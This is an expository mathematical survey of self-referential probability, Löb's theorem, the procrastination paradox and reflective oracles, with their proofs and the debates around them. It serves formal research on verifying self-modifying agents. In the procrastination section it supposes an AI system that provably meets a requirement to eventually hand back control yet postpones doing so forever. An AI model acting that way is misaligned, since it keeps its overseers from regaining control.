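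Most of the steps are routine, and the main idea is the definition of F. The members of F(P) are certain of the facts about P but needn't agree with P about anything else. For the 0.3 sentence G, if P(G) is 0.5, every member of F(P) is certain that P('G') > 0.3 and gives G probability 0. If P(G) is 0.2, every member gives G probability 1. If P(G) is exactly 0.3, the axioms require only that P('G') be within every positive distance of 0.3, so members can give G any probability from 0 to 1. This is the filled-in map of the threshold agent. Infinitesimals make the filling possible because P('G') can be infinitesimally above or below 0.3 without violating an axiom.

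The principle uses strict inequalities because of step 8. A value strictly inside an interval stays inside after a small enough change, but a value on the boundary may not. Closed intervals would also bring the paradox back. If P(G) = 0.3, then P(G) lies in the closed interval from 0.3 to 1, so the system would have to be certain that P('G') ≥ 0.3 and would give G probability 0 instead of 0.3.

### Where Tarski's theorem went

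The 2013 construction gets around Tarski's theorem by giving up the exact match between a sentence and the statement about it. It keeps classical logic, which every theory in the draw obeys, and diagonalization, which supplied G.

The closest L′ comes to expressing "φ is true" is P('φ') = 1. When G is the sentence with threshold 1, the system is certain of G and also certain that P('G') = 1 is false. The T-schema therefore fails for G, but only by an infinitesimal. The draft closes by remarking, as quoted in the *Walkthrough*, that Tarski's result is "in some sense an artifact of the infinite precision" involved in complete certainty.

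The infinitesimals have a drawback, however. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, points out that the construction badly fails the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of "some number has property φ" to be the limit of the probabilities of "one of 0, 1, ..., n has it". For the sentence with threshold 1, the system is certain that P('G') ≤ 1 − 1/n for some whole number n, but for each particular n it is certain that this is false. A verifier that trusted both kinds of statement would conclude that the system falls short of certainty about G by some definite amount, but would find no amount that fits.

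This happens in every version of the construction. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that any coherent P with the one-way principle gives probability zero to every set of standard theories, meaning those in which the whole numbers are the ordinary ones and the symbol describes ordinary probabilities. The proof uses the same G. For each ε > 0, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('G') lies strictly between 1 − ε and 1. Countably many of these statements hold together with probability 1, but no ordinary number satisfies them all. The post attributes the problem to countable additivity, the rule that probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events add up. Without that rule, one can put the whole distribution on standard theories and keep a version of the reflection principle.

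### Objections in 2013

Yudkowsky announced the result in a post called *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, and readers raised several objections there.

One reader's first objection was that the draft doesn't show that a formula of the original language L defines the function P. The reader thought the reflection principle had little force without something of the kind. The same reader suspected that the theorem was trivial, because an assignment using only 0 and 1 would satisfy it. This was true of the theorem as printed, because a missing prime mark had restricted the principle to sentences of L, which don't contain the symbol P. Christiano corrected the statement, and the existing proof already supported the corrected version. Over L′, which contains the symbol, 0 and 1 are not enough. For example, a sentence G satisfying G ⇔ P('G') < 0.5 can't have probability 0 or 1, because each value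 would force the other.

The correction answered the triviality objection but left open whether the probabilities are definable. The reflection axioms are the theory's only source of information about its probabilities, and writing down those axioms requires already knowing the probabilities. Tarski's theorem also limits how much this can be improved. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses it to show that no formula of arithmetic defines a probability over a full language extending arithmetic if the probability meets the Gaifman condition and treats the whole numbers as the ordinary ones. The 2013 function fails the Gaifman condition, so the result doesn't rule out a definable version, but the existence proof doesn't provide one.

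According to the announcement, the proof shows that something like P should exist but not how to compute it. One commenter explained that P cannot be computed exactly, because no program can give every theorem of Peano arithmetic a value above 1/2 and every sentence that Peano arithmetic refutes a value below 1/2. A coherent P that is certain of Peano arithmetic gives the theorems 1 and the refuted sentences 0, so no program computes it.

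Abram Demski worried that the principle runs in only one direction. Existing theories of truth can keep half of the T-schema, such as the step from A to "A is true", and some do so by making too many sentences true. Demski asked whether P could satisfy the principle in a similar way, by being certain of every sentence of the form a < P('φ') < b. Christiano replied that coherence prevents this, since the system can't be certain both that P('φ') is below a number and that it is above that number. Coherence also implies a weaker converse with closed intervals. Christiano would have preferred exact statements but was content to accept the limitation, which he compared to programmers not relying on two floating-point numbers being exactly equal.

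This works well for a verifier whose specification has some slack. A requirement that the probability of some action stay below 0.01 is easy to work with if the system is certain that the probability is below 0.009. It works less well for an agent that uses P to choose between actions, as an example from Gary Drescher suggests. Option B pays 5. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, where G ⇔ P('G') < 0.1. Since P(G) = 0.1, option A is worth 9 on average if the choice has no bearing on G. Suppose the agent takes B, and P accordingly gives "the agent takes A" probability 0. To evaluate A, the agent divides its probability for "G, and the agent takes A" by its probability for "the agent takes A". Both are infinitesimal at most, and the reflection principle doesn't constrain the ratio of two infinitesimals. The agent can therefore be certain that A would pay nothing, take B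 for that reason, and violate no axiom. Another participant, who had tried to build an agent on the theory, reported similar problems.

### Undefined sentences, ranges and revisions

The older approach, which leaves some sentences undefined, also rests on a fixed point, but of a different kind. Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth starts with no verdicts on any sentence and adds them in stages, never withdrawing one. The sentence 0 = 0 doesn't mention truth, so we can evaluate it directly, and at the next stage we can evaluate "'0 = 0' is true". A process that only adds verdicts has a fixed point for the same reason that a weakly increasing map on [0,1] has one, without assuming continuity or convexity. It also has a least fixed point, which contains only the verdicts the process produces when it starts from none, whereas Kakutani's theorem doesn't single out a solution. The liar sentence never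 receives a verdict, because evaluating it requires already having a verdict on it.

Campbell-Moore extends this to probability. The construction starts with a set of possible worlds, each with a probability distribution over all the worlds, which represents what an agent in that world would believe. Suppose an agent in one world gives probability 1/3 to worlds where ψ has been assigned true, 1/3 to worlds where it has been assigned false, and 1/3 to worlds where it has no truth value yet. Then "the probability of ψ is at least 0.3" is true and "at least 0.7" is false, whatever value ψ gets in the undecided worlds, while "at least 0.5" has no truth value yet. If ψ never gets a truth value in those worlds, its probability is the range from 1/3 to 2/3. The liar sentence gets the range from 0 to 1. In the least fixed point, so does the self-referential 0.3 sentence, to which the 2013 construction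 assigns exactly 0.3.

Most ordinary sentences still get a single probability instead of a range. If the distributions over worlds are countably additive, a version of the Gaifman condition holds for ranges, so the system doesn't believe that some number has a property while ruling out each particular number. An agent can also know its own probabilities exactly if the principle is stated with a truth predicate: if it is true that the probability of φ is at least r, then the agent is certain that it is. However, the ends of the ranges no longer obey the ordinary laws of probability. For example, when λ is the liar, the lower end of the range for "λ or not λ" is 0 instead of 1.

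Revision theory keeps classical logic and the ordinary laws but gives up the fixed point. One starts with an arbitrary guess about which sentences are true, re-evaluates every sentence on that basis, and repeats. According to *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2019), one then judges a sentence by how its truth value behaves over the repetitions. The truth value of "'0 = 0' is true" eventually stops changing, while that of the liar sentence changes forever.

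Hannes Leitgeb added probabilities to this in 2012 by using frequencies, and Campbell-Moore's *Self-Referential Probability* (2016) extended the construction beyond the finite stages. The probability of a sentence at each stage is the share of earlier stages at which it held. If the liar holds at the first stage, its successive probabilities are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, and they approach 1/2. The same rule applies to the 0.3 sentence, G. If its probability starts at 0, G holds at the first stage. Its probability is then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 at the next four stages. At the last of these, G holds again because 1/4 is below 0.3, so its probability rises to 2/5 and then starts to fall again. The probability rises whenever it is below 0.3 and falls whenever it isn't, by smaller and smaller steps, so it converges to 0.3.

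This sequence does not compute the fixed point, because every stage is a classical model in which G is either true or false, and the next stage may reverse it. To extend the sequence past the finite stages, Campbell-Moore needs a rule for which properties carry over to the limit. "The probability of φ is at most 1/2" can carry over, but "less than 1/2" cannot, since a sequence of numbers below 1/2 may converge to 1/2. The 2013 principle is also inexact at such boundary values. The sequence continues through infinitely many limits without reaching a final stage, and Campbell-Moore finds it problematic to call any one of its models the correct one.

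Another family of theories gives sentences truth values from 0 to 1. In a logic named after Jan Łukasiewicz, the negation of a sentence with value v has value 1 − v, so the liar sentence gets 1/2. *Infinitesimally False* explains that Brouwer's theorem guarantees consistent values for any finite collection of self-referential sentences, because every connective in the logic is continuous. Greg Restall showed in 1994 that the guarantee fails once a sentence can generalise over infinitely many others. Restall's sentence R is equivalent to "some Rₙ is false", where each Rₙ falls n times as far short of 1 as R does, down to a minimum of 0. If R has value 1, so do all the Rₙ, and R should have value 0. If R has any lower value, some Rₙ reaches 0, and R should have value 1. *Infinitesimally False* proposes letting R fall short of 1 by an infinitesimal, but leaves open whether the resulting theory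 contains its own truth predicate.

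## What a self-describing probability system cannot say about itself

The one-way principle holds for the function P from the 2013 construction, but the system may still give the principle itself a low probability. When the principle is a fact about P, call it outer reflection. Inner reflection is the same principle written as a single sentence of L′, to which the system gives probability 1:

P(for all φ, a and b: if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a < P('φ') < b') = 1) = 1.

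A mathematician who studies P from outside can use outer reflection, but an agent that relies only on what P is certain of needs the inner version. Suppose such an agent has to decide whether to hand a task to a copy of itself. It knows that the copy will act on P's probabilities, but not which sentences will matter, so it cannot check them in advance. It needs to be certain of a general principle that covers them all.

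### Why the system cannot have both

Jessica Taylor proved that a coherent P with outer reflection must assign probability 0 to inner reflection if it is also required to believe in its own coherence. Let C be the sentence "P is coherent, and it obeys the one-way principle for all sentences and rational numbers". C is true of P. Suppose that P(C) > 0, and take the sentence G with G ⇔ P('G') < 1.

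1. The base theory T proves that C implies P('G') = 1. For suppose C holds and P('G') < 1. The principle in C then gives P('P('G') < 1') = 1. The sentence inside the outer quotation marks is equivalent to G, and a coherent P gives equivalent sentences the same probability, so P('G') = 1 after all.
2. P is certain of every theorem of T, so it gives P('G') = 1 at least as much probability as it gives C. That probability is positive.
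3. P('G') = 1 contradicts G, so P(G) < 1.
4. By the weaker converse of outer reflection, P can give positive probability to P('G') = 1 only if P(G) = 1. This contradicts step 3.

So P(C) = 0, which means the system assigns probability 0 to a true statement about itself. C would require P('G') to be exactly 1, and the infinitesimals prevent this. The theorem ended the hope of giving the reflection principle some positive probability, however small, and letting an agent gain reflective power by conditioning on it repeatedly, because an agent can't condition on a sentence with probability 0 in the usual way.

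Either half is possible without the other, at least when T is true of the ordinary whole numbers, as Peano arithmetic is. Adding the sentence "P is coherent" to the reflection axioms in the existence proof gives a P that satisfies outer reflection and assigns probability 1 to its own coherence. The set F(P) remains non-empty because all the axioms are true when the symbol stands for P itself, and the other steps of the proof still hold.

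A coherent distribution Q can be certain of C. Let P have outer reflection, and let Q give probability 1 to every sentence that is true when the symbol stands for P, and 0 to the rest. Q is certain of C because C is true of P. But the symbol in these sentences refers to P, not Q. For instance, Q is certain that P('G') = 1, while Q(G) = 0.

### Error margins

The replies to Taylor's proof considered weaker inner principles that allow a small error ε, such as:

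if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε') > 1 − ε.

For any particular φ, a, b and ε > 0, outer reflection already makes the system certain that if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε') > 1 − ε. Suppose it were not certain. It would then give positive probability to the negation, which implies a < P('φ') < b. By the weaker converse, a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, so P(φ) lies strictly between a − ε and b + ε. Outer reflection makes the system certain that a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε, and a second application makes it certain that the probability of that sentence exceeds 1 − ε. This contradicts the assumption.

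The agent with the copy gets a separate certainty for each sentence, but no general principle covering all of them. One participant recalled that Christiano had a proof that the general principle fails when ε is small and the same for all sentences, but did not remember the details. The suggested approach was to build a liar sentence from a map that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor but moves every point by at least some fixed amount. Brouwer's theorem rules out such maps for finitely many probabilities, but they exist for infinitely many if the distance between two assignments is their largest disagreement on any sentence. The existence proof for P relied on letting different sentences converge at different speeds, which a uniform ε does not allow. The same participant warned that the argument might only rule out a slightly stronger principle. Another suggestion was to let ε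 depend on the sentence, but nobody had a good rule for choosing it.

### Löb's theorem

Systems that use proofs in place of probabilities run into an older obstacle. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The sentence □φ → φ then expresses that T is reliable about φ. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can prove that it is reliable about a sentence only if it already proves that sentence. If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ amounts to "T is consistent", and the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

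The proof uses a sentence L with L ⇔ (□L → φ).

1. T proves L → (□L → φ), by the choice of L.
2. T can reason about its own proofs, so it also proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. T proves □L → □□L, because a program can check a proof, and T can describe the check.
4. Together these give □L → □φ. By assumption T proves □φ → φ, so it proves □L → φ.
5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L. Then T proves □L, and therefore φ.

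*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, by Fallenstein and Soares, examines what this means for an agent that rewrites itself. The agent has a safe default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. It takes a suggested action only if it has a valid proof in T that the action is at least as good as the default. Suppose the component suggests becoming a new agent with the same design. To justify the switch, the old agent would argue that the new one will either use its default or have a proof that its choice is at least as good. This argument requires the principle that whatever the new agent proves is true. If both agents use T and T includes this principle, Löb's theorem applies, and T proves that the new default is no better than any other possible action. If the agent instead uses a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual axioms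 of set theory, it has no such principle, and the argument cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite.

One way around this problem is to use a hierarchy of theories. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven such rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way.

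Probabilities seemed to offer something better, because Löb's proof fails for P. When "P('φ') is at least 1 − a" replaces □φ, the system can be certain only of a slightly wider margin in step 3, but the last step needs the original margin. Löb's theorem also fails for P. The system is certain that P('0 = 1') is below 0.5, so it is certain of "if P('0 = 1') is at least 0.5, then 0 = 1", but it still gives 0 = 1 probability 0.

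### The procrastination paradox

An example Yudkowsky described in 2013 shows that avoiding Löb's theorem isn't enough. An agent wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. At every step it can press the button, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, the agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will be pressed later. Both are fine, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button.

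The argument becomes a theorem about an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, where each Tₙ proves that everything Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. Let Aₙ be "agent n presses the button" and Bₙ be "agent n or some later agent presses it". Agent n waits only if it has a proof of Bₙ₊₁ in Tₙ₊₁.

1. From the agent's code, Tₙ proves that either Aₙ holds or Tₙ₊₁ proves Bₙ₊₁.
2. Tₙ proves that in the second case Bₙ₊₁ is true.
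3. Aₙ and Bₙ₊₁ each imply Bₙ, so Tₙ proves Bₙ.
4. This holds for every n, so every agent can find the proof it needs in order to wait. If they all do, every Bₙ is false, although Tₙ proves it.

The theories may nevertheless be consistent. Tₙ proves that some agent from n onwards presses the button, but for each ordinary number m, it can also simulate agent m and prove that it waits. This makes Tₙ ω-inconsistent. It can be true only in nonstandard models of arithmetic, whose "whole numbers" include some larger than every ordinary number. In such a model, the agent that presses the button has one of these infinite numbers, which no agent in our world has.

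In 2014 Fallenstein showed that the probability system P also procrastinates, and Fallenstein and Soares describe the failure as almost the same as in proof-based systems. One version of the argument uses agents that accept 99% confidence, where agent n presses the button exactly when P(Bₙ₊₁) < 0.99. Inside the language, Aₙ is then equivalent to P('Bₙ₊₁') < 0.99.

Suppose P(Bₙ₊₁) were below 0.99 for some n. Since Bₙ₊₂ implies Bₙ₊₁, P(Bₙ₊₂) is below 0.99 too. Outer reflection then makes the system certain that P('Bₙ₊₂') < 0.99, and so certain that agent n + 1 presses the button. That makes P(Bₙ₊₁) = 1, which contradicts the assumption. So P(Bₙ) is at least 0.99 for every n ≥ 1, and no agent ever presses. If these probabilities are strictly above 0.99, outer reflection also makes the system certain of each agent separately that it waits. The system then gives at least 99% probability to a press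 at no ordinary time, which is possible because P gives probability zero to the standard theories.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* derives a similar result for agents that consult a reflective oracle. The oracle must assign probability 1 to "this agent or a later one presses the button", which is consistent with none of them pressing it.

One reader doubted that agents in real life could keep leaving the button to their successors forever. Another pointed out that the button does get pressed if the chain of agents must end by a deadline, because the last agent cannot expect a successor to act. The reply was that even with an infinite chain, a human sees immediately that someone has to press the button, so the formal reasoning is missing something. For a verifier, the paradox matters most when the specification requires something to happen eventually but sets no deadline.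 An AI system could be proved to meet a requirement to eventually hand back control and still postpone doing so forever.

### Which axioms a system can hold about its own certainty

The same division between what is true of a system and what can be asserted within it appears in axiomatic theories. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) starts from a small set of axioms for finitely additive probabilities, in a language that can express statements about those same probabilities. The set includes a rule that whatever is provable in the system has probability 1. Any principle added as an axiom therefore also has probability 1.

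This is why the axioms cannot include the candidate mentioned earlier, that if a sentence has probability 1, then the statement that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. Take G ⇔ P('G') < 1 again. The system proves that P('G') = 1 implies ¬G, so it gives that implication probability 1. If G had probability 1, the candidate would give P('G') = 1 probability 1, and ¬G would then have probability 1 too, which is impossible. The system therefore proves P('G') < 1, which is equivalent to G. By the rule, G has probability 1, a contradiction. Cieśliński and colleagues note that the candidate may still be true for every sentence under a particular interpretation of the axioms. The contradiction arises only when the system can prove the candidate.

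Two other additions fail in the same way. One is "if a sentence has probability below 1, the system is certain of this", and the other is its converse. No consistent extension of the axioms can prove the general statement that whatever it proves has probability 1, although that is one of its rules.

The 2022 preprint *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* adds the principle that, conditional on your probability for φ being a, your probability for φ should be a. Bas van Fraassen had called this uncontroversial. For G and a = 1, the principle requires G to be certain conditional on P('G') = 1. But that condition makes G false, so it must have probability 0. Its negation is G, so the system has proved that G has probability 1. By the rule, the system is then certain that P('G') = 1, which contradicts the condition having probability 0.

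The preprint also includes a countably additive version of the axioms. Like the theories of the procrastinating agents, this version is consistent but ω-inconsistent, and the preprint describes ω-inconsistency as almost as bad as full inconsistency. The finitely additive axioms, however, are true of the ordinary whole numbers under a suitable interpretation.

### Probabilities that no formula or program captures

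A verifier would also need a usable description of P. The undefinability result in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* has a stronger form for the sentences of arithmetic alone. If P gives probability 1 to Peano arithmetic and meets the Gaifman condition, then it gives probability 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one. Peano arithmetic proves every true sentence of the form "some number has property ψ" when a program can check ψ, so P gives these sentences probability 1. The Gaifman condition extends P's agreement with truth to more complex sentences, one quantifier at a time. P would then define truth for arithmetic, so by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic can define P.

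Without the Gaifman condition, a coherent probability function can be limit computable. One can build such a function by going through all sentences in order, adding each one unless the theory so far refutes it, and otherwise adding its negation. This produces a complete consistent theory, whose sentences get probability 1 and all others 0. Mixtures of such functions give less extreme probabilities. But no coherent probability function that is certain of Peano arithmetic has values that a program can approach always from below, or always from above, so one cannot know at any finite stage whether the current guess is too high or too low. The paper concludes that such a function is as useless for finite reasoners as one that no formula defines. A computable reasoner has to accept something weaker. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) refines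 its probabilities over time, including those for claims about its own probabilities.

### What can still be proved from inside

Many safety requirements have the form "at every time, this holds", unlike the statement the procrastinating agents got wrong, which had the form "at some time, this happens". Fallenstein and Soares report an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true things, in which each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is reliable about "at every time" statements, provided that a program can check each instance. Their example is "for every ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world up to time ℓ". An agent can use this sequence to justify any number of rewrites.

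Goals that extend over time can sometimes fit this form too. Suppose later rewards count for less, so that the total weight of all rewards is finite, and a program can compute the rewards and weights. The claim that one action's weighted total is at least as high as another's is then equivalent to a statement about all finite horizons, because rewards after any horizon can add at most the remaining weight. Fallenstein also suggested requiring the utility to be continuous in the agents' actions, so that sufficiently late actions make little difference, and then trying to prove an optimality result for reflective oracles.

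A system can even express its own truth if it lacks its own Gödel number, a numerical code for the system. *Self-referential theories* (2020) constructs families of true theories in which each theory expresses its own truth and the truth of the theories below it in a certain order. Each theory expresses a Gödel number for every theory below it, but only that it has some Gödel number itself. An agent that reasons about its own source code generally has its own Gödel number, so it cannot rely on this construction.

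## Reflective oracles: answering questions about machines that use the same oracle

Agents that know their own source code need a self-description that stays consistent under full self-reference. A reflective oracle provides this for programs instead of logical sentences. It answers questions about the probability that a program outputs 1, even when that program calls the oracle as it runs. The idea grew out of the self-describing probabilities of 2013. *Topological truth predicates* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2014) used a truth predicate to model agents that predict one another. Christiano commented that few readers would follow the model in that format. He said a version closer to computer science, which he had discussed with the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson in March 2013, had similar benefits. The 2015 paper by Fallenstein and colleagues uses programs instead.

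### The reflectivity condition

A probabilistic oracle machine is an ordinary program with two extra instructions. One flips a coin that lands heads with any chosen rational probability. The other sends a query to the oracle O, which returns 0 or 1. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a probabilistic oracle machine and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It represents the question "is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" M's code may also contain queries to O.

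Assume for now that M halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1. Write P(M = 1) for the probability that it outputs 1 when O answers its queries. O is reflective if, for every such M and p:

- O always answers 1 when P(M = 1) > p.
- O always answers 0 when P(M = 1) < p.

When P(M = 1) = p, O may give either answer, choosing at random with any bias. It draws each answer independently, even if a machine sends the same query twice, so the probability of the answer 1 for each query describes O completely.

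The inequalities are strict for the same reason as in the one-way principle for sentences, but here the imprecision at the threshold is a coin flip instead of an infinitesimal.

### The machine that returns the opposite answer

Let M be a machine that obtains its own code by Kleene's recursion theorem, sends the query (M, 1/2) to O, and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that O answers 1 to this query. Then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

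- If x < 1/2, then P(M = 1) is above 1/2, so O must always answer 1. That means x = 1, a contradiction.
- If x > 1/2, then P(M = 1) is below 1/2, so O must always answer 0. That means x = 0, a contradiction.
- If x = 1/2, then P(M = 1) equals the threshold, and O may answer at random.

So every reflective oracle answers this query with a fair coin flip, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). With a threshold of 0.3 instead of 1/2, the same argument gives 1 − x = 0.3. O then answers 1 with probability 0.7, and M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the value that the 2013 construction gives to the 0.3 sentence. The agent with threshold 0.3 needed its own coin with exactly the right bias, whereas M gets its randomness from the oracle.

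A cleverer program does no better. Suppose D runs a binary search with O to estimate its own probability of outputting 1 to within 0.01, then outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 if it is below. The first query is at 1/2. If O answers 1, the later answers narrow the range to just above 1/2, and D outputs 0. If O answers 0, the range ends just below 1/2, and D outputs 1. The consistent solution is again for O to answer the first query with a fair coin flip. Either estimate is accurate to within 0.01, but the coin determines which side of 1/2 the estimate falls on, and D's output depends only on that.

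Self-reference doesn't always determine a single behaviour. If a machine M sends the query (M, 1/2) about itself and repeats the answer, its probability of outputting 1 can consistently be 0, 1/2 or 1. Different reflective oracles can therefore give M different behaviour, and the definition allows all three.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The oracle's answers affect what the machines do, which in turn determines which answers are correct. An existence proof has to show that some oracle's answers are correct for all machines at once. Fallenstein and colleagues do this by following every machine one step at a time. They count the contents of a machine's memory as part of the machine, so one step of computation turns a machine M into another machine N, which has its own output probability.

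A candidate solution is a pair of functions, query and eval, where query(M, p) is the probability that O answers 1 to (M, p) and eval(M) is meant to be the probability that M outputs 1. There are countably many machines and queries, so a candidate can be written as an infinite list of numbers from 0 to 1. These lists form a non-empty, compact and convex set, as the assignments of probabilities to sentences do.

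Next comes a set-valued map f. For a candidate (query, eval), the set f(query, eval) contains every pair (query′, eval′) that meets two kinds of condition. For the oracle's answers, query′(M, p) must be 1 if eval(M) > p and 0 if eval(M) < p, and it can take any value from 0 to 1 if eval(M) = p. For the machines, the condition depends on what M does first:

| First step of M | Condition on eval′(M) |
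|---|---|
| An ordinary step, which turns M into N | eval(N) |
| A coin flip, which leads to N with probability r and otherwise to N′ | r · eval(N) + (1 − r) · eval(N′) |
| Halting | 1 if the output is 1, 0 if it is 0, any value for other outputs |
| A query (K, p), which leads to N after the answer 0 and to N′ after the answer 1 | (1 − q) · eval(N) + q · eval(N′), where q = query(K, p) |

The rest of the proof checks the hypotheses of the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem and then reads off the oracle:

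1. The sets f(query, eval) are non-empty and convex, because each number in the list is either determined or free to take any value from 0 to 1.
2. For the closed graph, suppose that candidates (queryₖ, evalₖ) converge to (query, eval), and that members (query′ₖ, eval′ₖ) of their sets converge to (query′, eval′). Each condition in the table is an equation between finitely many numbers that varies continuously with them, so it still holds in the limit.
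3. If eval(M) > p, then evalₖ(M) > p for all large k. Then query′ₖ(M, p) = 1 for all large k, so query′(M, p) = 1. The case eval(M) < p is symmetrical, and at equality there is nothing to check.
4. By the theorem, some pair (query, eval) belongs to its own set. Let O answer 1 to (M, p) with probability query(M, p).
5. For this pair, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within t steps, for every t. This is trivial for t = 0. If it holds for t steps, it holds for t + 1, because both sides are the same weighted average over the machines that M can become after one step. In the same way, eval(M) is at most 1 minus the probability that M outputs 0 within t steps.
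6. If M halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, the two bounds meet as t grows, so eval(M) = P(M = 1). The conditions on query are then the reflectivity conditions.

Steps 2 and 3 use sequences, which is valid only in a space where sequences are enough to identify every limit. Cole Wyeth raised this in a comment on *Multibit reflective oracles* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2015) and explained that the space here meets this requirement because the list of numbers is countable.

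The opposite machine M shows how the equations work. Ignoring the steps M takes to write its query, it outputs 1 if the oracle answers 0, and 0 if the oracle answers 1. The table therefore gives eval(M) = 1 − q, where q = query(M, 1/2), and the condition on query allows only q = 1/2.

The construction uses eval instead of the true output probabilities because the true probabilities can jump as O's answer probabilities change. Take a machine that repeats one query until the answer is 1 and then outputs 1, and let q be the probability that O answers 1. The machine outputs 1 with certainty if q > 0, however small q is, but runs forever if q = 0. The table's condition at a fixed point is eval = (1 − q) · eval + q. This forces eval = 1 when q > 0 and permits any value when q = 0, which fills in the jump as Kakutani's theorem requires.

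The proof gives no way to find the oracle, and Leike and colleagues note that it uses the axiom of choice. They also construct a reflective oracle by successive approximation. Fallenstein and colleagues also prove the stronger statement that, for any set R of queries and any oracle O, there is an oracle that is reflective on R and gives the same answers as O to all other queries.

### Machines that may never halt

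A machine that just loops turns into itself at every step, so the proof's only condition on it is eval(M) = eval(M), which any number from 0 to 1 satisfies. When a machine halts only sometimes, the proof still allows a range of values, but a narrower one.

Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.2, and runs forever with probability 0.3. The definition requires a single cutoff q between 0.5, the probability of a 1, and 0.8, 1 minus the probability of a 0. O answers 1 for thresholds below q and 0 for thresholds above it, and it may randomise at q. If q = 0.6, O in effect treats M as a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. It assigns 0.1 of the missing 0.3 to the output 1 and 0.2 to the output 0. This reassignment, known as completion, gives every machine a proper probability distribution over outputs. Another machine can find q to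 any chosen precision by binary search.

Researchers tried several ways of handling such machines. jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, describes an earlier version in which the oracle answered 0 about any machine that could fail to halt with some oracle, which made it awkward to define a predictor that averages over all programs. Leike and colleagues let O give any answer for every threshold between 0.5 and 0.8 in a case like the one above. A binary search could therefore end at different places on different runs, so they used the average. The 2015 proof already had the single cutoff, eval(M). *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* returned to it because it extends to machines with more than two possible outputs, where each output has its own cutoff and the cutoffs must add up to 1. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective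 Oracles*, also uses the single-cutoff definition.

Because O fills in missing probability, its answers need not reveal whether a program halts. Suppose we build a machine that runs a program and then outputs 1, and ask O whether the machine outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. If the program halts, O answers 1. If it doesn't, the cutoff can be anywhere, so O may also answer 1. Leike and colleagues prove that no machine solves the halting problem with every reflective oracle, though some oracles do contain the solution. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* shows that one can fix the cutoff of a looping machine at any number and extend this choice to a full reflective oracle. The digits of that number could encode which programs halt.

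*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) counts this arbitrariness as a conceptual drawback. A predictor that averages over all machines gives some weight to probabilities that no program produced, although its guarantees of eventual accuracy still hold. The paper constructs another oracle that answers questions only about the predictions of one such average, without filling in the missing probability. However, every agent that uses this oracle has the same prior beliefs, and for each bit of output, a machine must fix its number of queries before making the first one. The query restriction rules out optimal planning over an infinite future, which reflective oracles allow.

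### Choosing an action with one query

An agent that wants to maximise its expected utility could simulate the world many times for each available action and compare the average utilities. If the world contains other agents that do the same, the simulations never end. With a reflective oracle, the agent can pick the best action with one query and no simulation.

Suppose the agent chooses between actions 0 and 1. Let W(a) be a machine that simulates the world with the agent's choice set to a and returns the outcome, and let u assign each outcome a rational utility from 0 to 1. Define a machine E as follows:

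1. Run W(0) and W(1) once each, and note the utilities u₀ and u₁ of the two outcomes.
2. Output 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, and otherwise 0.

Let U₀ and U₁ be the expected utilities of the two actions. Averaged over everything random in the world, E outputs 1 with probability (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2. This is above 1/2 when action 1 is better, below 1/2 when action 0 is better, and equal to 1/2 in a tie. The agent's whole program is to send the query (E, 1/2) and take the answer as its action. O is reflective on this query if and only if the agent always takes a best action.

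For example, suppose action 0 always gives a utility of 0.3, and action 1 gives 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.85 in 40% of runs and 0.35 in the other 60%, which makes 0.55 overall. The oracle compares this exact probability with 1/2, so O answers 1 and the agent takes action 1, which has an expected utility of 0.4. The agent doesn't run E, and a single run would be poor evidence that action 1 is better, since E outputs 0 almost half the time.

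The method also handles ties, which approximate calculation can't do. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* notes that an agent with O can estimate both utilities to any precision, but no finite precision can establish that they are equal. The single query still returns an answer, and in a tie either answer is good. With more than two actions, the agent compares the best action so far with each remaining action in turn, which takes one query fewer than there are actions.

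### Several agents and Nash equilibrium

The world can also contain n agents of this kind, each with two actions, its own utility function and its own machine Eᵢ. When Eᵢ simulates the world with agent i's action fixed, it runs the other agents' programs. Each program makes one oracle query and stops, so the simulation ends even though the machines refer to one another circularly.

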